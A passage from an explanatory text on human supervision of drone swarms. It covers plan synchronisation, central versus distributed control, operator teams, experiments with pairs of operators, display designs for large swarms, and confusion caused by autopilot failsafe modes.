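People also double count sightings. An operator may see one on the map and then hear a colleague mention it over the radio. Unless the colleague says which drone made the sighting, the operator can easily mistake the radio report for independent confirmation.

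### When only some vehicles have the new plan

Disagreement about the plan can be more dangerous than disagreement about the surroundings. Suppose an operator removes the northern corner of a search area because a rescue helicopter is about to land there, but only nine of the twelve drones receive the change. The other three work properly but still follow the old plan, and their heartbeat messages show good batteries and working motors.

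The first protection is an acknowledgement, a reply confirming that a command has arrived. It may mean that the radio received the message, that the flight software accepted it, or that the vehicle has begun to act on it. If the display shows only a tick, the operator has to guess which.

If no acknowledgement arrives, the operator can't tell whether the network lost the command or the reply. Acknowledging the acknowledgement creates the same uncertainty about the new message, and no finite number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain. This is known as the two generals' problem. In practice the control station resends the command until a reply arrives, so commands need to be harmless when repeated. Repeating "fly to this point" is harmless, but repeating "fly 100 metres north" might send a drone 200 metres.

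Replies from hundreds of vehicles also take up airtime. RISE avoided this by having vehicles reply only to request missing messages, a method called negative acknowledgement. Silence can therefore mean that a vehicle received everything or that it received nothing. A vehicle also can't tell that a message is missing until a later one arrives. To save airtime, Taranta and colleagues cut the background messages announcing the latest sequence number to one every 30 seconds. If commands were sent this way, a vehicle that missed the last command before a pause might not find out for 30 seconds, in which time a drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 450 metres.

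Version numbers work better for the operator than acknowledgements. The control station numbers each plan, and every vehicle includes the number of its current plan in its heartbeat. The display can then show, for example, nine drones on plan 18 and three on plan 17. If the network loses a heartbeat, the next one repeats the plan number, whereas a lost acknowledgement is resent only if someone asks for it.

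A version number doesn't uniquely identify a plan if two control stations each issue a different plan 18. A hash of the plan's contents distinguishes the two, because different contents almost always produce different hashes. But a hash doesn't show which plan is newer, so a careful design sends both the version number and the hash.

The same method can check a vehicle's settings and software. Two drones can hold the same plan and still behave differently because one has an old no-fly zone or a different response to a lost link. RISE's heartbeat included a configuration hash, but the simulator used it to work out which sensors a vehicle should have. The closest thing in the heartbeat to a plan version was the name of the vehicle's active job.

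Some changes are unsafe unless every vehicle makes them, such as two groups of drones swapping altitudes. The control station can send the new plan in advance and wait until every drone confirms that it has stored it before ordering the switch, but a drone can still miss that order. A more robust plan would first move one group to an empty third altitude, so that a drone that misses the order stays out of the others' way. Checking that every vehicle has the same plan is easier before launch, while they are on the ground and in radio range. An unsent flight file contributed to a drone-show accident in Orlando in 2024.

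### Central or distributed control

How hard it is to keep vehicles and operators on the same plan depends largely on what assigns the tasks. In RISE, the operator drew a tactic on the map, and the control software broke it into jobs and announced them to the swarm. Each vehicle replied with a bid based on its distance from the job, its battery, its health and a few other factors. The software then compared the bids, decided the assignments centrally and sent them out.

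Taranta and colleagues chose this arrangement because it made clear which vehicles would take on tasks and when, and because it reduced traffic on an already struggling network. However, if the tasking program failed or lost contact with a vehicle, the operator could no longer command that vehicle. The team planned to fix this by running the program on the vehicles themselves.

RISE had already worked with a distributed alternative at Fort Benning in Georgia, where the company Heron Systems replaced the central bidding with auctions among the vehicles. A vehicle out of contact with the control station could still take on a task if it could reach another vehicle. This keeps the mission going, but the operator may learn of an assignment only after the vehicle has started work.

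If the network splits, each half of a distributed swarm may treat the other half as lost and reassign its work. In a search this wastes some battery, but in a delivery it could send two loads to one place and none to another. When contact returns, the halves can easily merge their lists of searched sectors, because a sector that either half has searched is done. But they can't merge two assignments of the same delivery, so the software needs a rule for cancelling one.

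A recent comparison comes down firmly on the side of central control. At the 2026 conference on Applied Human Factors and Ergonomics (AHFE), two researchers from the German Aerospace Center rated three architectures for missions in which failure could cost lives. The third, a hybrid, makes mission-level decisions centrally and leaves low-level behaviour to the vehicles. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, gave these ratings:

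| Measure | Central | Hybrid | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | high | medium | low |
| Human integration | high | low | low |
| Efficiency | high | high | medium |
| Adaptability | high | high | low |
| Communication robustness | medium, with backups | high | high |
| Fault tolerance | medium, with backups | high | high |

Central control with redundant command nodes and a mesh network rates best outright on two of the six measures, ties with the hybrid on two, and comes last on fault tolerance and communication robustness, even with the backups. These ratings don't support the abstract's claim that central control outperforms the alternatives on every measure.

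The ratings are also weakly supported, because Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich based them on what they took to be the consensus of earlier studies and ran no experiment or simulation of their own. Their improved central design is hard to distinguish from the hybrid, since it includes delegated decisions and vehicles that act on their own within broad limits. The argument therefore depends heavily on rating the hybrid "low" for human integration, the same as a fully distributed swarm, although the text says only that integration is harder than under central control.

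Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich's best argument is that an operator can question and correct one central plan more easily than the combined effect of many local decisions. That seems right, and it matches RISE's experience. But it depends on the operator being able to communicate with the swarm, and they concede that distributed control may be preferable where communications are poor or under attack.

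Redundant command nodes help when a computer fails, but three control stations on the same jammed channel are no better than one. Neighbouring drones may still be able to communicate because they are close together. Suppose a drone is 100 metres from its neighbour and 2 kilometres from both the operator and a jammer, and the jammer transmits with 100 times the power of the neighbour or the operator. If signal strength falls with the square of distance, the neighbour's signal reaches the drone four times as strong as the jamming, while the operator's is a hundred times weaker than the jamming. Whether the drone can receive its neighbour's signal at that ratio depends on the radio, but the operator has practically no chance of reaching it.

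If jamming cuts the link to the operator, a swarm that can reorganise itself will keep working without the operator's knowledge. The operator cannot supervise it live at that point, and so has to set limits beforehand on where the vehicles may go, what they may do and for how long. The sensible compromise is to assign tasks centrally while the link is good and let the vehicles fall back on agreed local rules when it fails. The operator then also has to track which arrangement each vehicle is following.

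### The team behind the single operator

RISE's headline figure of one operator for 174 vehicles leaves out a lot of people. Over several field experiments, the team had divided the work into five roles, according to how much one person could handle:

- The swarm commander set the objectives, made the mission plan and followed its progress, but did not command the swarm directly.
- The swarm operator turned the plan into tactics and reported what the swarm found.
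- The swarm health engineer watched the network and the condition of individual vehicles, and could take command of one at the operator's request.
- The field operations officer managed launch, recovery, repairs and safety.
- Field support staff moved and maintained the vehicles.

At Fort Campbell, one person filled each of the first four roles. Eight or nine people worked in field support, and an engineer from the radio supplier helped with the network. Taranta and colleagues expected to need less field support as the hardware improved.

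The commander, operator and health engineer used the same software for different purposes. The commander could open a list of intelligence messages, sorted by priority, and had to confirm reading them. The engineer's component readings would only have distracted the other two. Dividing information by role in this way is an example of shared situation awareness. The three worked from the same rooftop, so they could presumably settle most misunderstandings by talking. A team spread over several sites would have to rely more on the software to settle them.

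### Experiments with pairs of operators

Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute tested what two operators need to know about each other. Patel's doctoral thesis, *Improving Human Performance in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2020), covers eight user studies with 122 participants in total.

One of the experiments, which Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, describe, compared four ways of sharing information. Eighteen students worked in pairs, each with a tablet, to control nine small wheeled robots in the same room. They had eight minutes to move six objects into a goal area, for a maximum of eight points. Every pair played four times, in random order, with a different display each time:

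- no information from the robots or the other operator;
- labels on the robots in view, showing their task and heading, together with the other operator's commands to them;
- panels at the edge of the screen, listing all the robots and objects and the other operator's last three actions;
- both the labels and the panels.

The scores did not differ significantly between displays (p = 0.135). Participants liked having both labels and panels best, and rated the combination highest for the quantity and quality of information and for understanding what their teammate was doing and why. The labels alone described the robots most clearly, and trust was highest with the panels alone.

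In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) repeated the game with another 18 students and varied how partners could communicate. Partners could talk and gesture, see each other's actions on the tablet, do both, or do neither. Again the students preferred having both, and again the scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.848). Talking without the tablet view was best for understanding a teammate's intentions. Pairs talked mostly at the start, to agree on a strategy, and near the end, to coordinate the last moves.

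The third paper, *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021), moved the game online, with simulated robots and video calls. Fourteen people compared the displays, and another 14 compared the forms of communication. The combined options won both comparisons, this time by a wider margin, and talking while sharing information on screen also had the lowest reported workload. The scores still did not differ significantly.

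Patel and colleagues attribute the equal scores to practice, since each pair improved over its four games. Another, simpler reason may be that most pairs in the online version moved every object before time ran out, so a better display couldn't have raised their scores.

The awareness results come from the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire in which operators rate their own awareness. It measures how well informed people feel, and a screen with more on it could raise that feeling without making anyone better informed. The samples were also small, and the researchers tested 27 measures in each comparison, counting anything below p = 0.10 as at least marginally significant. Two or three measures would meet that threshold by chance alone. In the first study 14 did, so the general pattern is probably real, but no single rating deserves much weight. The experiments support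 giving operators both a shared display and a voice channel, mainly because people work more comfortably with them, but they don't show that pairs with both get more done.

### When one operator's picture is older

Twenty more people took part in an experiment on what Patel and colleagues call information loss, meaning longer gaps between screen updates. Each first worked alone with gaps ranging from zero to 2.5 seconds. As the gaps grew, participants took longer, reported a higher workload and waited longer between commands. Two stopped when the gaps reached 2 and 2.5 seconds. The researchers then chose 0.25 seconds as a comfortable gap and 2.25 seconds as an uncomfortable one.

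These gaps are quite short. If updates arrive without further delay, a screen that refreshes every 2.25 seconds shows information that is on average just over a second old, compared with 1.7 seconds in the earlier example of a drone network losing half its reports. But pushing objects with robots needs closer control than supervising a search, so the same gap might matter less to a swarm operator.

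The 20 participants then formed ten pairs and played with both screens fast, both slow, or one of each. Pairs with two fast screens finished soonest, and pairs with two slow screens finished last. When the screens differed, the partners' awareness diverged, and they gave significantly different ratings for the quality of their information, their spare mental capacity, their effort, their trust in the system and their understanding of what the robots were doing. Their ratings did not differ significantly when both screens were fast or both were slow.

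The operators' understanding of each other did not diverge, probably because the voice link worked normally throughout. This suggests that a simple safeguard for teams in different places is to keep voice on a separate link from the swarm's data and show each operator how old the other's picture is. Otherwise, an operator with an up-to-date screen may say "the drone by the bridge" when the other operator's screen still shows that drone by the church.

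Half the participants said they preferred to have the fast screen themselves. Five wanted the slow one so their partner wouldn't have to use it, and four preferred equal screens, even if both were slow, so they could share the work evenly. The last participant preferred the slow screen because it gave more time to think.

### Conflicting commands and handover

Two operators who can command the same vehicle will eventually give it conflicting orders. In the Worcester experiments, the last command to arrive took precedence. An operator could also lock an object to show that they intended to move it, and the lock appeared in red on their partner's screen.

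Having vehicles obey the last command to arrive is simple, but it can let an older command override a newer one. Suppose one operator sends a drone north over a link with a three-second delay. Two seconds later a second operator, who knows about a hazard there, sends it south over a fast link. The southward command arrives first, and the older one then overrides it. If both commands go to a group, some vehicles may receive them in one order and some in the other, and the swarm splits. Passing all commands through one station that numbers them solves the problem, but the swarm then depends on that station.

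Another solution is to give each operator separate vehicles. Patel and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by P.-J. Lee, Wang and others in which operators did better with their own robots than with a shared pool, where they could give the same robot conflicting goals. But fixed groups can leave one operator overloaded and another idle, so operators need a way to hand over vehicles, as they also do at the end of a shift.

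The main danger in a handover is that both operators believe they are in charge, or that neither does. In a safe procedure, the first operator stays in control until the second explicitly accepts, and every vehicle and control station is then told who is in command. A numbered record of control helps for the same reason as a numbered plan. If an operator hands over 20 drones and 17 confirm the change, the other three may still obey the old station, and both operators need to know which three.

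The incoming operator also needs information that a map of current positions doesn't show. This includes commands awaiting confirmation, vehicles out of contact and the last plan each received, and any limits or lost-link settings the outgoing operator changed. Some of it may exist only in the outgoing operator's memory, for example that drone 7 has already turned back twice for no obvious reason. A spoken briefing, in which the incoming operator repeats back the main points, is a good way to pass this on.

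Software can accidentally hide gaps in what an operator knows. RISE's commander had to confirm having read important messages, which is a sensible check on one person's awareness. But if a replacement took over the same screen, messages the first commander had confirmed would already be marked as read, even if the replacement had never seen them.

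## Displaying many vehicles at once

RISE's control software kept a row of data for each vehicle, and each heartbeat had fourteen fields. With 174 vehicles, there are over 2,400 values, many of which change from second to second. Nobody can read that much, so the display must omit most of it or condense it, and operators rarely notice missing information.

Suppose 100 drones are searching a town. The designer could draw 100 icons, or one icon for each team of ten. An outline around the whole swarm or a point at its centre would be simpler. A heat map would colour each part of the town by how many drones are near it. Or the screen could show only numbers, such as the average battery level and the share of the town searched.

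| Display | What it shows well | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One icon per vehicle | each position and state, stragglers, odd movements | totals, which the operator has to count, and any vehicle underneath another icon |
| One icon per subgroup | how many vehicles are on each job | differences between members of the group |
| Outline or centre point | roughly where the swarm is | gaps, splits and nearly everything about single vehicles |
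| Heat map | where vehicles are dense or sparse | which vehicle is where, its state and its heading |
| Numerical summary | totals, averages, progress | where anything is |

Icons for individual vehicles can crowd a display even when there are only 20 of them. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) describes the tablet display from the experiment in which 31 people guided 20 robots past hazards. Active robots were dark blue, disabled ones light blue and trapped ones yellow. Participants could zoom in, but the robots bunched together so closely that the designers didn't let them select individual robots. More than half the robots reached the target in about two thirds of the tasks, so the display was good enough for that job, but the experiment didn't compare it with any other display.

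### Steering by the centre of the swarm

It seems obvious that an operator who can see every vehicle will do better than one who sees only a summary. Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, tested this with an online game. Players used the arrow keys to steer a simulated swarm, and each key press pushed every robot in the same direction. The game gave them one of four views at random:

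- every robot;
- the outline, or convex hull, of the outermost robots;
- the average position;
- the average position inside an ellipse that showed the spread.

Players were fastest with the average and ellipse, followed by the average alone, then every robot, and finally the outline. Becker and colleagues had expected players to slow down as the display showed less information. In a later analysis, *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017), the average alone ranked first and the average and ellipse second, with the other two unchanged. The differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 2.69 × 10⁻¹⁹), but the p-value partly reflects the number of games and doesn't measure the size of the advantage. Early testers found 100 moving robots overwhelming, while the ellipse felt like a single spongy tool.

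The game favoured summaries because players could not command individual robots and so could not act on information about them. An operator who can recall a damaged drone has more use for knowing its position. Still, the result is good evidence that extra detail can slow people down when their commands apply to the whole group.

The outline did badly because a single robot stuck behind an obstacle stretched it across the screen. If 99 drones are inside a square 100 metres wide and one straggler is a kilometre from the square's edge, the straggler makes the outlined area six times as large but moves the centre of the swarm by only about 10 metres. An operator who sees only the outline will think the swarm has scattered, and one who sees only the centre won't learn that a drone is missing.

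### When a summary misleads

A centre point does not show where the drones are when the swarm splits. If 60 drones are at the west end of a straight road and 40 are at the east end, one kilometre away, the centre point is 400 metres east of the western group, at a spot with no drones.

Adding the spread doesn't help much. The standard deviation of the positions along the road is about 490 metres, and an ellipse extending that far on either side of the centre would include the western group but miss all 40 drones in the east. A single swarm spread evenly along 1.7 kilometres of road would have the same centre and standard deviation. The operator needs to see either the number of groups or the individual dots to tell the two situations apart.

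A health summary can also hide which drones are failing. If a display reads "97% normal" for 100 drones, the three failing ones might be three of many cameras over an empty field, or the three relays that connect the other 97 to the operator.

The percentage also doesn't show whether the three faulty drones are in the same team. If the drones fly in ten teams of ten and faults occur at random, the chance that all three are in one team is about 0.7 per cent. Three faults in the same team therefore suggest a shared cause, such as a jammer or a bad batch of batteries, and the operator may want to move the team's other seven drones.

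The operator also has to know which drones the percentage includes. If 20 of the 100 drones have gone silent and the software leaves them out, a display could read "100% normal" based on only 80 reports. Counts such as "77 normal, 3 faulty, 20 silent" take little more room and are much harder to misread.

Averages can hide an emergency in the same way. An average battery level of 60 per cent could mean that every drone has 60 per cent, or that 90 drones have 65 per cent and the other ten have 15 per cent and are about to come down. Showing the lowest value next to the average would be an easy improvement.

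### The Southampton heat-map study

A heat map avoids the worst problem of a centre point, since a split swarm appears as two patches. *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming* (Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 100 people watched two 35-second videos of 50 simulated drones. The first showed each drone as a black dot, and the second showed the swarm as a heat map. Participants rated each display on standard questionnaires for usability and acceptance.

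Participants rated the heat map above the dots for both usability (36.8 against 31.9) and acceptance (34.6 against 29.7). Partial eta squared was 0.185 for usability and 0.232 for acceptance, so the average difference between a participant's ratings of the two displays was about half the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences roughly followed a bell curve, about three in ten participants rated the dots at least as highly as the heat map.

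The participants then chose the display they would prefer in different circumstances:

| Circumstance | Individual drones | Heat map | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger swarm | 21 | 79 | yes |
| Little time | 28 | 72 | yes |
| Showing motion and coverage | 31 | 69 | yes |
| Limited communication | 43 | 57 | no |
| Plenty of time | 43 | 57 | no |
| Being transparent with the operator | 44 | 56 | no |
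| Detecting errors | 74 | 26 | yes |

These results are opinions about two short videos. The participants controlled nothing, and nobody tested whether they understood what the drones were doing. According to Divband Soorati and colleagues' description, the dots always came first, which may have favoured the heat map because participants had already seen a swarm by then. The heat map was also compared with a weak alternative, fifty identical black dots with no colours to show status. The study supports using a heat map as an overview of a large swarm, but it doesn't show that operators work better with one, and participants preferred the dots for finding faults. Divband Soorati and colleagues therefore suggest adding individual drones to the heat map as a diagnostic tool.

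A heat map of drones needs a rule for handling old position reports. If the software draws the map from last known positions, a drone that crashed an hour ago will still add colour to the map where it fell.

The interface that the Southampton team built after the survey gradually lowers the confidence assigned to old observations. It uses two maps, each a grid of 40 by 40 cells. A belief map records what the drones have observed, such as a fire, and a confidence map records how much to trust each observation. At every simulation step, the interface multiplies the confidence by a number slightly below one. If that number were 0.99, the confidence in a cell would halve after 69 steps if no drone revisited it.

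The operator steers the swarm by editing the confidence map, because drones fly towards cells with low confidence and away from cells with high confidence. As a result, one colour has two meanings. A low-confidence cell may be one that no drone has visited lately or one that the operator has marked for a search. If the operator marks a dangerous area with high confidence to keep drones out, the map shows it as thoroughly explored. Drawing the operator's marks in a separate pattern would remove the ambiguity.

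### Comparing 800 dots with four boxes

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence, because its participants had a task to perform. The researchers simulated four groups of 200 drones each, called collectives. The drones behaved like honeybees choosing a nest. They searched within 500 metres of their base, returned to report the targets they had found, and recruited other drones to the targets they favoured. A collective committed to a target once 30 per cent of its members supported it, and moved there at 50 per cent. The operator tried to get each collective to the most valuable target in range, twice in a row. To do this, the operator could send drones to investigate a target, tell a collective to abandon one, or order the move.

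One display drew all 800 drones as dots, with colours for those still searching, those favouring a target and those committed to one. The other replaced the dots with one box for each collective. Each box had four quadrants, one for each state a drone could be in, and a brighter quadrant meant more drones in that state. In both versions the operator could open windows with exact numbers. About once a minute, while the task continued, the experimenters asked a question about the situation, such as which collectives were investigating target 3.

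| Measure | Individual dots | Abstract boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 65.3% | 89.9% |
| – perception | 58.6% | 91.7% |
| – comprehension | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| – projection | 65.5% | 89.9% |
| Decisions that chose the best target | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Average time per decision | 4.32 min | 3.97 min |

The gap in awareness is very large (about 1.6 standard deviations), but the time saved is small (about 21 seconds, or a fifth of a standard deviation).

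Roundtree and colleagues also ran the simulation without an operator, and the collectives picked the best target about 74 per cent of the time. Operators who saw the dots therefore sped up the choices but hardly improved them, while operators who saw the boxes made the choices both faster and better.

The operator's need to count dots is a more likely reason for this result than clutter, the usual explanation. To judge whether a target had the support of 60 drones out of 200, the operator had to estimate the number of green dots in a moving crowd, whereas the software had already done the count for the boxes and windows. Clutter doesn't fit well because, by the paper's figures, 800 dots covered only 2.5 per cent of the screen, and a single window about a target covered as much of it as 514 dots did. The people with the boxes had slightly more of their screen covered, because they kept more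 windows open.

Several things limit the result:

- The comparison joins two separate experiments, with 28 people at Oregon State University using the dots and 28 at Vanderbilt University using the boxes. Nobody assigned them to a display at random, and the software and screens differed too. The Vanderbilt group reported less skill at video games, so experience doesn't obviously explain their advantage.
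- Two thirds of the awareness questions depended on information in the windows. The successful display was really boxes plus numbers on request.
- People using the boxes reported more mental demand, and the usability measures overall pointed in both directions.
- Every decision concerned a group. Nobody had to find a broken drone.

Earlier experiments that Roundtree and colleagues review also gave conflicting results. Abstract displays did worse when operators had to move a swarm to a place while avoiding something, but they did as well or better when the communication bandwidth varied. This suggests that a display should match the unit the operator makes decisions about, which is the group when the operator is choosing which group goes where.

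A summary display can hide drones that have missed an order. In the simulation, a few drones sometimes failed to follow when their collective moved its base. Drones received orders only at the base, so these stragglers might never get the order to abandon a target, and the target's window could still show some support. Some operators repeated the order, which had no effect. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that the window should show zero support as soon as the operator gives the order. That would stop the repeated commands, but the window would then show the order rather than what the drones were doing. A label such as "abandoned, 4 drones not reached" would prevent the confusion without hiding the stragglers.

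### Overview first, detail on request

In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave designers a rule for displays with too much data: overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand. For a swarm, this means the operator starts with groups, opens one that needs attention, and then selects a vehicle.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent multi-drone display for a mixed-reality headset. The pilot looks down on a three-dimensional model of buildings, with a flat map and a written status board alongside. The display shows the selected drone in detail, including its heading and its camera's field of view, and the other drones as simple rings. It shows the camera picture from the selected drone only.

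An early version of this design automatically centred, rotated and zoomed the model to follow the selected drone, but pilots complained that they lost track of the wider mission. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a gentler zoom and a marker above the drone. The flat map also stays in place as a stable overview when the pilot zooms in on the model.

Six experienced pilots used the system to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting five buildings. They took SAGAT, the pause-and-question test of awareness, three times in each session, with scores from 0 to 1:

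| What the questions covered | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the drones | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Progress of the mission | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

As the fleet grew, the pilots kept most of their understanding of the mission but lost much of their knowledge of the drones, with nearly all of that loss occurring between five and ten drones. Their score for naming the buildings where drones were working rose from 0.65 to 0.80, probably because the question got easier. With 15 drones and five buildings, "all of them" is a reasonable guess.

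The experiment had six pilots and tested only one display, so it can't show whether another design would have done better. The number of GPS faults also grew with the size of the fleet, which gave the pilots more to remember. But the pattern is consistent with the earlier results in favour of groups, and two of the pilots asked to monitor and control the drones grouped by building. One suggested giving each group a colour.

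If a display groups drones by building, the designer has to decide whether a drone belongs to the building it is assigned to or the one it is next to. These are usually the same, and the operator needs to know when they aren't. A group icon could show the number of drones assigned, the number present and the worst fault among them, for example "Library: 5 assigned, 4 present, 1 low battery". The operator can then leave the group closed unless one of the numbers looks wrong.

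An operator who has to repair or recover a vehicle still needs to see it individually, because the average state of 84 drones' compasses would hide a single failure. RISE's health engineer could swipe on a vehicle's name to move the map to it, and draw the letter "h" to open a list of its components. Green meant that a component was working normally, yellow that its condition was intermediate, red that it was critical and grey that it was missing. Other gestures opened the vehicle's camera pictures and logs.

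Showing detail on request also works only if something prompts the operator to ask for it. Status fields will show a flat battery, but a drone can fly in slow circles while all its status fields are normal. An operator has a fair chance of spotting one circling dot among a hundred moving in straight lines, but almost no chance of spotting it on a heat map. Software can flag vehicles whose movement doesn't fit their task, but it detects only the kinds of odd behavior its designers thought of, so it's worth keeping a view of individual vehicles within easy reach.

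### Colours and shading in RISE

RISE drew one icon per vehicle on the map, with a symbol inside it for the vehicle's current or latest tactic. The designers had tried detailed 3D models of the vehicles, which looked better, but dropped them because they had no clear advantage. Icons were green for idle vehicles, blue for those busy with a task and red for those manually disabled.

In the list of colours given by Taranta and colleagues, orange marked both "killed" vehicles and "unknown" ones, whose heartbeats had stopped arriving. An operator who saw five orange icons might therefore send replacements when waiting or sending a relay would make more sense. A hollow icon for "unknown" would have distinguished the two, including for people who have trouble telling colours apart.

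Other colours changed their meaning from one part of the screen to another. Green stood for an idle vehicle, a working component or a completed tactic, and red for a disabled vehicle, a critical component or a failed tactic. People can learn this, but it gives them more to remember when they are busy.

The shading of the map itself was better. The software used each vehicle's position and camera direction to calculate which surfaces in a 3D model of the town the camera could see, and stored the time of each sighting. It then shaded the town in three ways:

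- dark sepia for places no camera had covered;
- full colour for places covered recently;
- a gradual fade to magenta for places covered some time ago, complete after twenty minutes.

At Fort Campbell, the swarm commander used the shading to check progress and change the plan to cover more ground. A figure such as "80% searched" couldn't have supported that decision because it doesn't include where the remaining 20% is or when the rest was searched.

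The shading depends on the vehicles' reported positions and on the model. If a drone's reported position is off by one street, the software colours the wrong street. If a lorry that isn't in the model blocks the camera's view, the software still colours the area hidden behind it.

A twenty-minute fade may also be too long when searching for anything that moves. The colour fades evenly, so a street has lost only a quarter of it after five minutes, when a person walking at 1.4 metres per second could have gone 420 metres. A shorter fade would be safer when searching for people, but the fade could probably be longer when searching for damaged buildings.

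### Drawing the age and uncertainty of a vehicle's position

RISE's map shading faded gradually, but a vehicle's icon kept its normal colour until the seven-second limit and then turned orange. A designer could instead fade each icon gradually as the vehicle's last report gets older, and keep a separate symbol for a vehicle that has never reported.

Fading warns the operator that a position is old, but not how far the vehicle may have gone. The circle that marks an uncertain GPS position can show this too, if it grows with the age of the report:

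radius = position error + greatest likely speed × age of the report

For a drone that can fly at 15 metres per second and knows its position to within 3 metres, the radius is 33 metres after two seconds and 153 metres after ten.

The circle is larger than necessary for a drone that is following a known route. In that case, the display can leave a solid mark at the last reported position and draw a hollow icon where the drone should be by now. The operator must be able to tell the two apart, because the hollow icon shows a calculated position, which will be wrong if the drone has turned back.

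Circles also bring back the crowding problem. If a map two kilometres wide fills a screen 1,920 pixels across, the ten-second circle has a radius of nearly 150 pixels, and a few dozen would cover the town. The overview could draw circles only for vehicles whose exact position matters, such as those near a no-fly zone or another aircraft. For the rest, the group icon could show the age of the oldest report.

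A newly reported position can still be uncertain. In the FleetScape simulation, losing GPS added a random error to the drone position shown in the headset. Pilots then used the miniature drone for a rough location and the camera picture for precise flying, which is sensible, although they could see only one drone's camera at a time. One pilot said that the 3D model gave enough confidence to fly without looking at the camera picture. That may be fine with good GPS, but without it, a sharply drawn drone next to a wall can be badly misleading. An uncertainty circle wide enough to touch the wall would be a useful warning.

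Since an old report and a poor GPS fix can produce the same circle, the display should show the report's age separately, at least for the selected vehicle. A number is better than a shade. Roundtree and colleagues' boxes used brightness to show how many drones were in each state, but users still opened the windows to get the figures. Fading can draw the operator's attention to a vehicle, and a label such as "last report 12 s ago" then lets the operator decide whether to wait, look for it or send another.

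## Knowing which mode the swarm is in

An operator may have an accurate, recent position for every drone and still be unable to predict what pressing "continue" will do. The effect depends on each drone's mode, and a drone in a swarm is in several modes at once.

### Five layers of mode

| Layer | Examples | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight mode | hold, mission, return, land | the operator or the drone's autopilot |
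| Task | scan sector 4, relay messages, wait | the software that divides up the work |
| Tactic | search the town, surround a building | the operator, or the end of the tactic |
| Control | task software, swarm operator, health engineer | a takeover or a handover |
| Fallback | none, lost-link hold, low-battery return | an event that the drone detects |

A change in one layer may not show in another. If the software gives a drone a new sector to scan, the drone may reverse direction while its flight mode stays "mission".

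RISE had a similar stack. Taranta and colleagues describe tactics that relied on primitives, which are actions for individual robots, and primitives that relied on algorithms. They contrast this with ROS2swarm, a software package whose robots can't change tactic without a complete restart. Operators can easily keep track of the tactic that way, but few would accept the restriction.

The layers matter most when one command goes to many vehicles. Say an operator pauses twenty drones and presses "continue" a minute later:

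- A drone in an ordinary hold goes back to its route.
- A drone whose sector has gone to a neighbour in the meantime flies somewhere else, or has nothing to continue.
- A drone that the health engineer is steering by hand ignores the button, or in a careless design flies off in the middle of the engineer's inspection.
- A drone already flying home on a low battery keeps going.

Most of these responses are sensible, but an operator who expected twenty drones to resume their routes will be surprised by several of them.

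The control layer is particularly easy to lose track of. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue system with a "task mode", in which software allocates areas to the drones, and a "command mode", in which the operator can allocate areas or fly a drone by hand. The centre of the screen also has two modes, one for the map and one for a single drone's camera. Xu and colleagues list changes of control among the most mentally demanding moments in supervising automation, partly because someone who has only been watching may be slow to step in. The hardware can make this worse. In the 2006 crash of a Predator B drone, a lever that adjusted the camera at one console setting cut off the fuel at another.

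### Changes the operator did not order

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the events that can make a drone running this autopilot change mode on its own. The main ones are:

| Event | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Battery runs low | usually a warning, then return, then an immediate landing |
| Just enough flight time left to get back | return, by default |
| Ground station link lost | hold, return, land, stop the motors, or nothing |
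| Drone crosses a boundary | warning, hold, return, land or shut down |
| Position estimate becomes too poor | a multicopter holds its height but no longer its position |
| Wind too strong | nothing by default, but the owner can choose hold, return or land |
| Other aircraft nearby | warning, return or land |

If several of these events happen at once, PX4 takes the most severe of the chosen actions. A drone set to return when it loses its manual controller and to land when it loses the ground station will land if it loses both. If this happened over a lake, the drone would land in the water while an operator who remembered only the first setting expected it to return.

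For most of these events, PX4 first puts the drone into Hold for a set time so that the user can notice the problem and override the response. This works well for one drone, but if twenty drones enter a five-second hold together, the operator has a quarter of a second for each. If the cause is a lost link, the operator can't use that link to intervene.

Two similar aircraft flown by the same operator may also respond differently to the same event. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, part of the Evo Tactical drone's manual, explains that the aircraft continues its mission by default when it loses contact, because its owners expect to lose contact when they fly with the stealth switch on. The sister version returns by default after 60 seconds without contact, according to DeltaQuad.

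Task reassignment can spread one of these changes through the swarm. When drone 7 returns home with a low battery, the software gives its sector to drones 6 and 8. Both now have further to fly, so they reach their own battery limits sooner, and the software reassigns more sectors. Ten minutes later, half the swarm may have new tasks without any order from the operator.

An order can also take effect long after the operator gave it. *Expected mode after failsafe recovery?*, a thread on the ArduPilot forum, describes an aircraft that lost its radio signal and began its automatic return. During the outage the pilot moved the mode switch to Manual, and when the signal came back the aircraft changed to Manual and crashed. One participant suggested that the aircraft should ignore the switch until the pilot moved it. A developer replied that it already did, but the pilot had moved the switch after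 the failsafe began. A swarm display that queues commands for drones out of contact could cause the same accident on a larger scale, so it should list the waiting commands and let the operator cancel them.

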